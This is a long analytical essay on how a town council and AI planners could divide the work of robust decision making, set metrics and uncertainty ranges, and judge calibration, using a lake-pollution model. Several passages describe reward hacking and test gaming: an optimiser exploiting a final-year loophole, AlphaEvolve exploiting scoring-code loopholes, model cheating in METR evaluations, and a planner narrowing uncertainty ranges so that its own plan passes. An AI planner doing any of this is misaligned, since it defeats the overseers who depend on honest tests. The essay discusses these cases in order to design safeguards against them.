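The same thing happens at the lake. A council might declare in advance that one more clean year is worth 1 percent of farm income. If the lake is already clean in 98 years out of 100, the council may not want to pay 2 percent for the last two. If it is clean in only 40, the council may be willing to pay far more than 1 percent for the next one. A fixed exchange rate will be wrong in at least one of these cases. Council members may find it fairly easy to choose between two actual plans, one with 3 percent more income and one with five more clean years. They can also agree on a plan without agreeing on the reasons for it, and Lindblom thought such agreement was the practical test of a good policy.

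Lempert and colleagues accept this argument in a footnote to their 2003 report. They write that people should make ethical and political judgements while choosing among specific plans, citing Lindblom's observation that decision makers are often most comfortable doing so. They say that by the end of an analysis, decision makers should know which futures and values they have treated as unimportant by choosing one plan over another. In RAND's method, people therefore weigh values late in the analysis.

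This doesn't rule out the freeze, because the council can list metrics without weighing them. It can freeze "farm income" and "clean years" as metrics without deciding how much of one it would give up for the other. The planner then has to return a range of plans, each of which could improve on one metric only by doing worse on another, and the council weighs the metrics when it chooses among them. If the council instead gives the planner a single formula that adds the metrics together, it makes the mistake Lindblom described. The planner will search for the plan that scores highest on the formula, and the council may never see the plans it would have preferred.

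Keeney argues the other side in his 1992 book *Value-Focused Thinking*. He recommends that people think about their values before their options, because people who start from the options tend to consider only how those options differ. Bond and colleagues cite an experiment by Leon, published in 1999, in which people who started from values produced a more inclusive picture of the decision than people who started from alternatives.

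His argument is stronger when an AI system supplies the options. If every plan discharges its waste into the same stream, comparing the plans won't prompt the council to consider the stream. A planner that presents its plans before the metrics exist may also influence the metrics, even if nobody intended it to. Council members who already favour a plan can choose metrics that suit it.

Keeney also recommends using specific options to help people discover objectives, so the disagreement is narrower than it looks. The two positions are compatible if reviewers write their metrics first, look at some trial plans, add any metrics they had forgotten, and then freeze the list. The trial plans should come from a source other than the planner whose work the reviewers will judge, because that planner's plans would influence which metrics they remember to add.

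### From an objective to a formula

Even when the list of objectives is complete, each objective still has to be turned into a metric, a number that a computer can calculate. There is usually more than one way to do this for an objective like "protect the city from floods."

Quinn, Reed and colleagues (2017), in *Rival Framings*, studied this choice in the Red River basin in Vietnam, where reservoirs generate electricity, supply farms with water and protect Hanoi from floods. Analysts usually pick one mathematical version of these goals and optimise for it. The researchers instead wrote several versions, optimised the operation of the same reservoirs for each and compared the resulting policies. Policies that minimised expected flood damage, a seemingly sensible goal, generated more electricity but left a higher risk of catastrophic floods.

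An average can hide this. Suppose one policy for running a dam causes 1 unit of damage in each of 99 ordinary years and 50 in the worst year of the century, while another causes 0.5 in each ordinary year and 90 in the worst. The average damage is 1.49 a year under the first policy and about 1.40 under the second, so a planner told to minimise the average would choose the second, despite its much greater damage in the worst year. This would happen even though the reviewers had listed flood protection as an objective and the average was a reasonable way to measure it.

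Quinn and colleagues conclude that testing several framings makes unintended consequences less likely. *Implications of Preference and Problem Formulation on the Operating Policies* (Giuliani and Castelletti, 2016) reports a similar result for systems with several reservoirs, where the way analysts formulated the objectives could significantly improve performance or cause "severe unintended consequences". When the analysts tested the policies on random inputs not used in the optimisation, success depended at least as much on how they formulated the objectives as on how well they optimised.

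This is a problem for the premise that setting the test takes less skill than finding the plan. In these studies, water management specialists could tell which formulas were bad only after optimising under several and looking at the results. A council that writes one formula and freezes it cannot make that comparison. If possible, it should ask for a trial run of each candidate formula and look at the resulting plans before committing to one.

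### The robustness rule is a value choice

Reviewers who have settled on their formulas still need a robustness rule. The choice of rule can change which plan ranks first, as it does for the two plans in the earlier regret example. Plan A scores 10 in one future and 4 in the other, while plan B scores 6 and 7.

| Rule | Plan A | Plan B | Recommended plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average score | 7 | 6.5 | A |
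| Smallest largest regret | 3 | 4 | A |
| Highest worst score | 4 | 6 | B |
| Highest best score | 10 | 7 | A |
| Most futures with a score of at least 5 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | B |
| Most futures with a score of at least 8 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | A |

Further study of the lake or the dam would not show which rule is correct, because each reflects a different attitude to risk. Averaging the scores means treating the two futures as equally likely, which is a strong assumption for people who say they do not know the odds. Using the worst score suits people who cannot tolerate a bad outcome. The last two rows use the same rule with different pass marks and give opposite answers, so the pass mark is a value choice too.

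Lempert and colleagues prefer robustness based on regret but acknowledge that it doesn't suit everyone. An entrepreneur who will risk a great deal for a fortune, or a leader whose group wants to overturn the established order, may care most about the few futures in which a huge gain is possible. Lempert and colleagues mention Yakov Ben-Haim's "opportunity function" for such people, but expect most of their own audience to worry more about losses.

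Lempert and colleagues also repeat several criticisms that Savage made of his own rule of minimising the largest regret. The rule can give too much weight to an unlikely disaster. In a group it can be undemocratic, because a view held by one person counts as much as a view held by a thousand. People can also manipulate the result by lying about how much weight they give to different futures. Lempert and colleagues try to reduce these problems by having a group explore many values and expectations together, and by showing where a chosen plan does badly. The proposed procedure includes less of this discussion, so its result depends more on the rule itself.

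Worst-case rules also have a practical weakness, because their results depend on the single most extreme outcome in the sample, and another thousand simulated years will contain a different worst flood. Quinn and colleagues found that such objectives were unstable and gave a poor picture of the trade-offs. A town may be right to care about the worst case, but it would do better to measure, say, the worst 1 percent of years.

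The people who write the metrics should therefore also write the rule. A planner that chose the rule could decide whether the town adopted plan A or plan B, even though it could not alter the scores.

### How much the future should count

The discount factor is also a value choice, but it is not always listed among the metrics. Pei and colleagues list it as a deep uncertainty, whereas Lempert and colleagues put the discount rate with the metrics. Both placements are defensible because deep uncertainty includes disagreement about values.

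The number matters a great deal over the periods that these methods cover. With a yearly factor of 0.99, a benefit that arrives in 50 years keeps about 60 percent of its value. With a factor of 0.93, it keeps less than 3 percent:

$$\frac{0.99^{50}}{0.93^{50}}\approx\frac{0.605}{0.027}\approx 23$$

Suppose a treatment plant takes 1 unit of benefit from the town today and returns 10 units in 50 years. At a yearly discount factor of 0.99, that return is worth about 6 units today, so the plant is worth building, but at 0.93 it is worth only about a quarter of a unit, so the plant is not. The same return counts about 23 times more under the higher factor. The plant breaks even at a factor of about 0.955.

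If the council treats the factor as a metric, it sees these results separately and has to argue about them. If it treats the factor as an uncertainty, a computer might sample values evenly between 0.93 and 0.99 and report that the plant pays off in about 58 percent of futures. Choosing a different range would change that percentage even if nothing about the plant changed, and reporting it this way presents a disagreement between residents as a probability.

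In the proposed division, reviewers list both the metrics and the uncertainties, so the town controls the discount factor whichever list it is on. A strict reading of the rule against setting one's own test would allow an independent scientific agency to set the uncertainty ranges instead. If the discount factor were listed as an uncertainty, lake scientists would then decide how much the town's grandchildren count. It is safer to list the factor with the metrics and report each plan's results under two or three different values.

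### Who does the scoring

Someone also has to measure each metric. A computer can calculate discounted benefit from a plan's releases, but a criterion such as "community strengthening" calls for judgement, which an AI system can supply at low cost.

Bina, Luong and colleagues (2025), in *On Large Language Models as Data Sources for Policy Deliberation*, fixed the metrics in advance for a study of local climate policies in the United States. The researchers chose the policies and the criteria themselves, then had GPT-4 score every policy on every criterion. Nine of the criteria concerned quality of life, including health, the local economy and access to services, and two more covered how far a policy reduces climate change and how far it helps people adapt. The researchers turned the scores into a ranking with TOPSIS, a standard method that favours options close to an imaginary best option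 and far from an imaginary worst one.

Members of the researchers' own lab also scored the policies after a briefing, and their ranking roughly agreed with GPT-4's. Bina and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 can produce a starting point for discussion, which people should then revise. That conclusion seems fair, though the evidence is modest. The human scorers were mostly students, with a few faculty members, and the researchers say that such scorers may be badly mistaken or subtly biased. Agreement between a model and one university lab is also weak evidence that a town's residents would give the same scores. The researchers suggest that policy makers should perhaps assess effects on well-being only in consultation with representatives of the public.

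The study also shows how people can write every criterion and still leave part of the metric to the AI system. If GPT-4 gives a new bus route 8 for community strengthening and a park 5, it has done much to define what community strengthening means. To fix such a metric in advance, reviewers also have to fix the scoring procedure, for instance by scoring some examples themselves and checking that the AI system's scores match. The planner should not do the scoring, for the same reason that it should not write the uncertainty ranges.

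### Metrics under strong search

It is hard to write metrics that match what people want, and even a metric that worked well as a description can fail as a target once a planner starts searching. This is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when governments try to use them for control. The popular version is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

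A mild form of this problem involves no trickery. Suppose each plan's score equals its true quality plus a random error, and that quality and error are independent and follow bell curves of the same width. On average, half of the winning plan's lead over a typical plan is then error. If a planner submits 10 plans, the winner's score overstates its quality by about 1.1 standard deviations. If it submits 1,000, the overstatement is about 2.3. The town still gets a better plan from the bigger search, since true quality rises by the same amount as the error, but the plan falls further short of its score.

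The harmful form appears when a planner can raise the score by damaging what the metric stands for. The council's two metrics, discounted benefit and the number of years the lake stays below its tipping point, allow this. Suppose the model runs for 100 years and checks the phosphorus at the start of each year. The release in year 100 would affect only the level in year 101, after the checks have ended. Under one possible plan, the town would release 0.04 a year for 99 years, keeping the phosphorus at about 0.14, and then release 1.04 in the final year. With no natural inflow, the level would jump to about 1.14, far beyond the tipping point of 0.54, and the lake would not recover. The plan would still score 100 clean years out of 100, and with a discount factor of 0.98, its benefit would be nearly 8 percent higher than without the final release.

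No one on the council would propose this, so the council is unlikely to guard against it. An optimiser that searches over a hundred yearly releases will routinely find it.

Researchers have seen the same thing in mathematics, where people can state goals far more exactly than a town can. AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which language models write and rewrite programs while scoring code selects the best ones. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner (2025) applied it to dozens of problems and reported in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* that it often exploited loopholes in the scoring code instead of solving the problem. For example, the code checked some conditions at only a finite number of points when they had to hold everywhere, so a candidate could pass at those points and fail in between. The researchers could repair the scoring code because they could recognise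 false solutions, but the repairs took real effort.

The lakeside council would also need to recognise bad answers, which would be harder than in geometry, where a false solution is false by definition. Whether a plan scores well on "clean years" without providing the intended benefit depends on what the council meant by the term, and its members may not agree.

Even professional evaluators can get very different results depending on how they count cheating. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR reported that the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending only on how METR counted the attempts in which the model had cheated. METR did not consider the figures robust.

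The council would need to make a similar decision about the plan that pollutes the lake in year 100. It can close that gap by running the model for another 50 years after the last release and counting those years too. For gaps it has not found yet, it needs a rule, set before the planners start, that a plan loses its score if it succeeds in a way the metric was plainly not meant to reward. Somebody has to apply that rule case by case after seeing the plans, so at least one part of the metrics cannot be fixed in advance.

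## Whether people should set the uncertainty ranges

Uncertainty ranges determine how hard it is for a plan to achieve what the metrics define as a good result. A plan that only has to work in a lake that clears quickly can allow far more pollution than one that must also work in a lake that clears slowly. Whoever sets the ranges therefore has a good deal of control over which plans pass.

### What one lower bound does to the lake

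Suppose the recycling exponent is 2, the natural phosphorus inflow is a constant 0.02 a year, and nothing varies at random. The exponent and inflow are the defaults in EMA Workbench's *lake_models.py*, open-source code for experimenting with the lake problem. The file also sets the removal rate *b* at 0.42.

The phosphorus level *P* holds steady when the total inflow, *I*, equals what the lake removes minus what it recycles:

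$$I=bP-\frac{P^2}{1+P^2}$$

In a clean lake, the right-hand side grows as phosphorus rises, because removal at first outpaces recycling. Then recycling catches up, and the right-hand side peaks and falls. The height of that peak is the largest steady inflow a clean lake can take. With any more, the phosphorus never settles at a low level. The peak comes where the slope is zero:

$$b=\frac{2P}{(1+P^2)^2}$$

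Solving this for two removal rates gives the following.

| | *b* = 0.42 | *b* = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Phosphorus level at the peak | 0.234 | 0.158 |
| Removal at that level | 0.0983 | 0.0474 |
| Recycling at that level | 0.0519 | 0.0244 |
| Largest total inflow | 0.0464 | 0.0230 |
| Natural inflow | 0.0200 | 0.0200 |
| Left for the town | 0.0264 | 0.0030 |

If the range for the removal rate starts at 0.42, a plan can release about 0.026 a year and pass in every future, but if it starts at 0.30, the limit drops to about 0.003. The total pollution the lake can tolerate each year only halves, but natural inflow accounts for 0.02 of it in both cases, so the town's permitted pollution falls roughly ninefold. The town's income from polluting falls by the same factor because it is proportional to the release.

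If a plan has to pass everywhere in this range, the result depends mostly on the lowest removal rate, since a lake with a faster rate can tolerate larger releases. Under a regret rule, the highest rate matters too. If the lake clears quickly, a town that releases 0.003 gives up most of the income it could safely have had, so its regret is large.

Widening the range is not always safer, either. SALib, an open-source library for testing how models respond to their inputs, uses removal rates from 0.1 to 0.45 in its version of the lake. With an exponent of 2, the natural inflow alone tips the lake at any rate below about 0.28, which covers roughly half of that range. A council that required the lake to survive at every rate in the range would therefore have to reject every release plan, even one to release nothing. Lempert and colleagues make the broader point that an ensemble containing every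 imaginable future would support no useful argument about policy.

### What a planner could do with the ranges

A planner that could set the uncertainty ranges could rescue a failing plan by narrowing the range for natural inflow or for the removal rate. If a plan to release 0.026 a year fails because the range for the removal rate starts at 0.30, the planner can call 0.30 unrealistic and start the range at 0.42. The change can look respectable because the planner can cite real studies of lakes that clear quickly and leave out the other studies. Any training that rewards a planner for plans that pass would encourage this.

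The same trick works when the town compares plans by regret. Savage's warning about people who lie about their weights on different futures also applies to ranges, because a range is a crude set of weights that assigns zero to every future outside it.

A small lie about the futures can change which plan wins. In the earlier example, plan A's largest regret was 3, in future 2, and plan B's was 4, in future 1. With equal weights, A wins. If the town multiplies each regret by the weight of its future, B wins once the weight on future 1 drops below three-sevenths, or about 43 percent. Someone who favours B therefore only has to claim that the weight is 42 percent instead of 50. Leaving future 1 out of the range has the same effect.

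Adding futures can also change which plan wins. If the planner adds a third future in which A scores 0 and B scores 5, A's largest regret rises to 5 and B wins again. So when the town ranks plans by regret, a planner that may widen the ranges but never narrow them still has some room to manipulate the result.

Letting the planner set the uncertainty range is a problem even when the planner is honest. If it estimates the removal rate at 0.42, it will design a plan for 0.42 and probably test that plan at values close to 0.42. The test then relies on the same estimate as the plan, so it cannot show that the estimate is wrong. Singh and colleagues found that a strategy that maximised expected utility performed severely worse on every objective when they re-evaluated it under deep uncertainty. They could see this only because they tested the strategy on assumptions that were not used to design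 it.

These are good reasons to keep the planner away from the ranges. They don't show that people would write good ones.

### How well people judge ranges

Psychologists measure calibration by asking people for a low and a high estimate of some quantity, far enough apart that they are, say, 90 percent sure the true value lies between them. Over many questions, a well-calibrated person's 90 percent intervals contain the true value 90 percent of the time.

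Most people do much worse. In *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates*, Soll and Klayman (2004) asked people for ranges for facts such as the year of the first hot air balloon flight. The right answer fell inside the ranges much less often than people expected. Overconfidence was much milder when people chose between two possible answers, so they seem to have particular trouble with ranges.

Expertise doesn't necessarily make people's ranges more likely to contain the true value. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates: What Does Expertise Buy You?*, report that when people give ranges they are 90 percent sure of, typically only about 50 percent contain the true value. They asked information technology professionals and students at the University of California, San Diego, about both the technology industry and the university, so that each group was expert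 in one subject and not the other. The experts' ranges were centered closer to the true value but were also narrower, so they contained it about as often as the novices' ranges did.

Overconfidence could have a large effect on the lake. Suppose the council's lake scientists are 90 percent sure that the removal rate is between 0.38 and 0.46. If their errors follow a bell curve and their 90 percent intervals contain the truth only half the time, a true 90 percent interval would be about 2.4 times as wide, from 0.32 to 0.52. The safe release is about 0.018 a year at the bottom of the scientists' range, but less than 0.007 at the bottom of the wider one.

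Physicists have the same difficulty with quantities they measure professionally. In *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, Henrion and Fischhoff (1986) compared the uncertainties reported in past measurements of constants such as the speed of light with the errors that later became apparent, and found that the reported uncertainties were consistently too small. Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999), in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*, describe the "surprise index" that Henrion and Fischhoff used, which is the share of new results that differ from the old result by more than 2.3 of the old standard deviations. The index would have been about 2 percent if the old error bars had been right, but it was between about 10 and 40 percent.

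Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, found a similar pattern in a much larger comparison of 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities, from medicine to particle physics. Under a bell curve, two results should differ by five or more standard deviations less than once in a million comparisons. Such disagreements occurred up to 100,000 times more often than that.

Long-range planning depends less on physical constants than on forecasts of things like population and energy use, where past errors have been larger relative to the stated uncertainty. Hammitt and Shlyakhter fitted past errors with a curve that allows for overconfidence. Under a bell curve, about 5 percent of true values should fall more than two stated standard deviations from the estimate. Under their curve, the share is about 25 percent for physical and environmental measurements and almost 50 percent for projections of population and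 energy consumption.

The energy figures come from nearly 400 projections of American demand in 1990, which forecasters made in 1983, 1985 and 1987. The later projections were generally more accurate, but the forecasters had also narrowed their ranges, so the errors were as large as before relative to the ranges. (The forecasters never said how sure they were of their ranges. The analysis assumes 68 percent, which Hammitt and Shlyakhter call conservative.)

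Some experts, such as weather forecasters predicting rain, give well-calibrated probabilities. Hammitt and Shlyakhter attribute the forecasters' calibration to practice on many similar cases and quick feedback. A scientist who estimates how a lake will behave in 2070 has neither the practice nor the feedback.

Widening every range may not be enough to correct reviewers' estimates. The psychologist Marc Alpert and the decision theorist Howard Raiffa found that twice as many true values fell outside people's 50 percent ranges as inside, but they warned that the error varied too much between people and questions for advice to widen every range to be enough. The blog post *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), which quotes them, adds that someone who knows people's ranges are too narrow may already have widened hers, and nobody can say whether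 she should widen it again.

Changing how the question is asked works better. In one experiment, people's 80 percent intervals contained the true value 39 percent of the time when they gave the range in a single answer, and 57 percent of the time when they answered separate questions about the low end and the high end. Haran, in a doctoral dissertation, divided the whole span of possible values into intervals and had people assign a probability to each, with the total fixed at 100 percent. This produced significantly higher hit rates than asking for a 90 percent interval. A council could do the same with its lake scientists, who would then have to assign a probability to a removal rate below 0.30 instead of leaving it out without comment.

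### How well AI systems judge ranges

Small language models from a few years ago were just as bad. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) tested models such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku on estimation puzzles from the Science Olympiad, an American school competition. One puzzle asks how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. The models' 99 percent intervals contained the answer about 65 percent of the time. Asking GPT-4o-mini for 99 percent intervals instead of 90 percent intervals raised the share that contained the answer only from 63 to 64 percent.

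*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested larger models on 1,000 questions about quantities in the news, such as the size of the world's silver shortage in 2025. The models could search an archive of about 320,000 articles, all predating the answers. None of the 11 models reached the 90 percent target. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest at 79.1 percent, and DeepSeek v3.2 was last at 61.5 percent. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company. All 11 did poorly on very large quantities, and for answers above 100,000, most models' intervals contained the true value less than 65 percent of the time.

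The best result so far comes from economics. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave six models the published plans of studies, most of them randomised trials, and asked them to forecast the effects. The main sample had 1,459 questions from 36 papers, and each model forecast only results that came out after its stated cutoff date. The 80 percent intervals from five of the models, including GPT-6 Astra, contained the reported effect between 74.7 and 82.9 percent of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from 80 percent. Those from the oldest model, GPT-5.1, did so 65.3 percent of the time. The models also tended to give wider intervals where their errors were larger.

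This success may not carry over to other subjects. In *Predictive Credit* (2026), 80 percent intervals for the results of machine-learning experiments contained the true result only 46 to 54 percent of the time, and only 24 to 31 percent of the time when that result was not close to zero. Giving the forecaster fuller information widened the intervals by about a fifth, but they did not clearly contain the true result more often.

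| Who gave the intervals | Stated confidence | True value inside |
|---|---|---|
| People, typical result (McKenzie and colleagues) | 90% | About 50% |
| Experts and lay people (Hammitt and Shlyakhter) | 98% | 55–80% |
| Small models, puzzles (Epstein and colleagues) | 99% | About 65% |
| Eleven models, news (Qin and Andriushchenko) | 90% | 61.5–79.1% |
| Machine-learning results (*Predictive Credit*) | 80% | 45.8–53.5% |
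| Five recent models, economics (Vivalt) | 80% | 74.7–82.9% |

The rows don't amount to a contest, because the people and the models answered different questions. Direct comparisons do exist for forecasts of events. Vivalt cites a July 2026 report by the Forecasting Research Institute, whose title states that AI models have "likely reached parity" with superforecasters on ForecastBench. Superforecasters are people with exceptional records at predicting events, and ForecastBench is a running test of such predictions. (Vivalt's own summary, that AI has been doing better than humans, goes further than that title.)

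Models have matched the best human forecasters, but Qin and Andriushchenko point out that forecasting benchmarks mostly use yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. Soll and Klayman found that people are much less overconfident when choosing between two answers than when giving ranges, so skill at one may not transfer to the other. The model tests cited here also all had answers within months, and nobody has tested whether a model's range for 2070 will contain the true value.

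Correcting a forecaster's intervals from outside can help where similar cases exist. Epstein and colleagues used conformal prediction, in which the forecaster first answers practice questions with known answers. The analyst records how far each true answer fell outside the forecaster's interval, counting the distance as negative if it fell inside, and then widens every later interval by the amount that would have captured the desired share of the practice answers. With 99 practice questions and a 90 percent target, that amount is the 90th smallest distance. After this correction, the models' intervals contained the true answer about as often as stated, and the method would work equally well on a lake scientist's intervals. But it relies on the practice questions being like the real one. A few dozen well-studied lakes might provide practice questions for the removal rate, but there is no comparable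 set for how a region's farming will change over fifty years.

The overconfidence research therefore gives the council reason to distrust its own first guesses, but little reason to prefer human estimators to recent AI systems. People are probably no longer more skilled than these systems at estimating answers to questions that resemble the tests.

### Estimating a value and deciding what to survive

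Setting an uncertainty range takes more than skill at estimation. Whoever sets the range must estimate how likely the removal rate is to be below 0.30, which depends on the lake. They must also decide how unlikely a future has to be before a plan may ignore it, and no measurement of the lake can settle that.

Suppose everyone accepts a forecast in which the removal rate follows a bell curve centred on 0.42 with a standard deviation of 0.05. Deep uncertainty usually means there is no such agreement, but even if people did agree, the council would still have to choose a row in this table.

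| Chance of a slower lake that the council will ignore | Bottom of the range | Largest safe release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 0.338 | 0.0095 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.304 | 0.0036 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.265 | None |

Even if a perfect forecaster could supply the bell curve, the people who will bear the result should choose the row, because that choice is a judgement about risk, like the choice of a robustness rule. If the lake tips, the town has to live beside it, and if the council is too cautious, the town's farmers lose income. A 1 in 100 chance of losing the lake may be acceptable to a town with three other lakes but unacceptable to one that gets its drinking water from this lake.

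An expert who gives a single range has usually combined a judgement about which values are likely with a judgement about how much risk to accept. The council might receive "0.34 to 0.50" from its scientists and take it for a finding about the lake, when it partly reflects the scientists' view of how much danger the town should accept. The council would do better to ask for probabilities across the whole span of possible values, as in Haran's experiments, and decide for itself where the range should end.

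### Where ranges come from in practice

Published work on robust decision making rarely starts from a single expert's interval. In their study of sustainable development, Lempert and colleagues reviewed the literature and chose stand-in stakeholders to represent a range of opinion in the debate. They also limited the ensemble using existing knowledge, which included physical or economic laws, such as the conservation of matter, and judgements, such as that average economic growth over the whole century was unlikely to exceed 4 percent a year. They could also rule out combinations of values if one quantity can't be large when another is small.

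Their argument for variety uses an example from 1893, when the American Press Association asked 74 commentators to predict life in the 1990s. One foresaw that businesses would communicate by electrical transmission, and another expected a three-hour working day. Nobody in 1893 could have known which predictions would come true, but a planner who kept them all would have had some of the right ones.

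For the lake, this approach might mean taking each end of the range from one side of the local argument. If the farmers' consultant says the removal rate is 0.45 and the anglers' consultant says 0.30, the range runs from 0.30 to 0.45. Neither side can complain that the council ignored its view, and both are more likely to accept the results. Lempert and colleagues value this highly because they want an ensemble to include the futures each group expects and some that make the group question its assumptions.

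The weakness is that a debate shows where people disagree, but they may also be ignorant about things they agree on. For example, both consultants might assume that the natural inflow will stay at 0.02, and the range would then miss the danger of heavier rain washing more soil into the lake. The method also rewards exaggeration, because an anglers' consultant can make every release fail by saying 0.25 instead of 0.30.

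RAND's practice of discarding far-fetched futures late in the analysis could deal with such exaggeration, but it conflicts with the freeze in the proposed division. Once the planners have submitted their plans, everyone can see which plan would benefit from deleting a future, so people end up arguing about the plans instead of whether that future is plausible. The council could instead keep the range and report the removal rate at which each plan starts to fail. Members who think a rate of 0.25 is absurd can then openly discount a failure at that rate.

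### What AI-generated scenarios add

An AI system can add to the list of futures with little effort. If the council asks a language model what might go wrong with a lake, the model may well list heavier rain, an invasive mussel or a leaking sewer, and the exercise is worthwhile if even one suggestion is new to the council. Some uncertainties will still be missing, such as how often a treatment plant breaks down, because nobody has proposed a treatment plant yet.

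A long list isn't necessarily varied, though. Both of the pathways that Zeng and colleagues' software produced for the Dutch nitrogen crisis assumed a slow public. In a starker case from *Predictive Credit*, 109 of the 111 forecasts that committed to a direction predicted improvement. The forecasts were right 58.6 percent of the time, while always predicting improvement would have been right 57.7 percent of the time. A generator with that bias could write a thousand scenarios and include hardly any in which things get worse, even though those are the scenarios that make plans fail.

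Epstein and colleagues suggest that ranges may be narrow because a model behaves as though each answer drew on only some of the possibilities, and on different ones each time. If so, an analyst could ask for a range many times and build a wider one from the extreme answers. They prove that this would recover the correct range in the long run, provided their explanation is true.

Recent models' answers may not vary enough for repeated sampling to work well. When Vivalt repeated identical requests, the two sets of forecasts had an average correlation of 97 percent. Scenarios might vary more than those forecasts of single effects, but asking the same system again looks like a poor substitute for asking a different source. Asking for futures in which a named plan fails is probably also better than asking for "plausible scenarios" in general.

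### Whether the tester has to be human

The case against planners writing their own ranges is that they have a stake in the result and that the test would share the plan's errors. Both problems can also arise when people set the ranges. A council member who farms beside the lake gains if the range for the removal rate starts at 0.42. A reviewer with no stake can still copy the planner's error into the test by asking the planner for a sensible rate and writing down the answer.

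An AI system can avoid both problems if a different developer built it, nobody rewards it according to which plan wins, and it does not see the plans before the freeze. It is uncertain how independent two such systems are. The 11 models that Qin and Andriushchenko tested came from several companies, yet all were overconfident in the same direction, so being a separate product is not enough to make a system independent.

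Combining two uncertainty ranges helps more when their errors are independent than when one copies the other. Suppose a lake scientist's range contains the truth half the time, an AI system's range contains it three-quarters of the time, and the council uses a range from the lower of the two minimums to the higher of the two maximums. If their errors are independent, both ranges miss in only one case out of eight, so the combined range contains the truth at least 87.5 percent of the time. If the scientist's range succeeded in exactly the same cases as the AI system's, the second range would add nothing. That is impossible here because their success rates differ, but it is close to what happens when one copies the other.

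In the realistic version of that case, the scientist is right only when the AI system is also right, and the combined range may still contain the true value only 75 percent of the time.

Independence also depends on what information the planner is given. If that includes the range's lower limit of 0.30, the planner can set its release at almost exactly 0.003, and that plan tips the lake if the true removal rate is 0.29. The council could guard against this by withholding part of the test from the planner and trying the leading plans on removal rates slightly outside the published range.

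For the removal rate, then, being independent of the planner matters more than being human. A well-calibrated AI system with no connection to the planner would set that range better than a council member who relied on the planner's briefing. A lake scientist and an AI system working separately would probably do better than either alone. The council still has to decide how unlikely a ruined lake must be before a plan may ignore that possibility, and to approve the range that follows from that decision.

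## What AI planners can propose as policy levers

The proposed division leaves the levers to the planner. A planner can choose levers from a list that people wrote, search for good settings of levers that people defined, or invent new levers.

In the lakeside town, the council could list three pollution limits and ask the planner which is best. It could instead define one lever, the amount of pollution released each year, and let the planner search for the best values over a hundred years. Or it could ask what the town might do about its lake, and the planner might propose a treatment plant or a scheme that pays farmers to plant reeds along the streams. With more freedom, the planner gives the council more ideas, but the council finds it harder to notice what is missing.

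### Choosing from a list

*DeLLMa* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) found that asking a language model directly for a decision under uncertainty could give poor results, especially as the problem became more complex. Those models are now old, and the weakness matters less here because the proposed procedure uses a simulation to compare the plans.

A bias towards certain kinds of options may be harder to remove. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, describe how models including ChatGPT and Claude handled seven basic choices in business strategy. The models mostly preferred differentiation to commoditization, augmentation to automation and long-term strategies to short-term ones, even when the company's details changed. A planner with this bias might recommend the same fashionable remedy for every lake. When the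 council has written the list of options, it can at least see which ones the planner passed over.

### Searching the settings of known levers

Robust decision making originally began with a few plans that people wrote and then improved. This can be slow because, according to *Using Many-Objective Optimization and Robust Decision Making*, planners who start with a plan that is far from robust may need several rounds before they are satisfied with it. *Many objective robust decision making for complex environmental systems undergoing change* (Kasprzyk, Nataraj and colleagues, 2013) introduced a version in which a computer generates the plans. *Including robustness considerations in the search phase of Many-Objective Robust Decision Making* (Eker and Kwakkel, 2018) explains that the two versions differ in where the plans come from, and that analysts still test the plans across many futures and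 look for the conditions that make them fail.

The search uses an evolutionary algorithm, which starts with random plans, simulates them all and keeps the better ones. It then makes new plans by combining parts of the plans it kept and adding small random changes, and repeats the process many times. In the lake problem, a new plan might take its first 50 yearly releases from one earlier plan and its last 50 from another, with a few of the numbers raised or lowered slightly.

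When there are several metrics, the algorithm compares plans by dominance. One plan dominates another if it is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. Suppose one plan earns the town 90 units of income and keeps the lake clean for 95 years out of 100, while another earns 85 and keeps it clean for 90. The algorithm drops the second plan because it is worse on both metrics. A plan that earns only 60 but keeps the lake clean all 100 years survives, because no other plan keeps it clean that long. The algorithm returns every plan that no other plan dominates, and the council chooses among them. The council therefore doesn't have to weigh income against clean years until it has these plans to compare, which meets Lindblom's objection.

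Kasprzyk (2010) studied a case in the Lower Rio Grande Valley in Texas, where irrigation takes 85 percent of the water and users trade water in an active market. A city had to set rules for buying water options and leases over ten years. He asked whether the city could make its supply more reliable and reduce its surpluses while paying less, and searched for undominated plans on up to six objectives. *Many-Objective Robust Decision Making for Water Supply Portfolio Planning Under Deep Uncertainty* (2012) describes the later steps, in which the researchers tested each plan in many futures and looked for the assumptions that most affected its cost-effectiveness, efficiency and reliability.

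Kasprzyk also illustrates why it helps to see the whole set of plans. In his example, a little extra cost removes a lot of error at first, but later reductions become very expensive. A council that saw only one plan would not know whether it was getting a large improvement for little money or paying heavily for a small one.

The set can become too large to discuss, though. If 1,000 plans had random, unrelated scores, about 7 would be undominated on two metrics and about 270 on six. Adding metrics to cover everyone's concerns therefore lengthens the list. A person or system then has to cut the 270 plans to the handful that a council can debate, and will have a large influence on the result.

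The search can also discard the plans that a cautious town needs most. In the original version, the algorithm searches in a single reference future, and the analysts consider other futures afterwards. Suppose the reference future has a removal rate of 0.42 and a steady natural inflow of 0.02, and the metrics are income and clean years. Yearly releases of 0.026 and 0.003 both keep the lake clean throughout, but the larger release earns more, so it dominates the smaller one. The algorithm therefore drops the smaller release, even though it is the only one of the two that would also be safe at a removal rate of 0.30.

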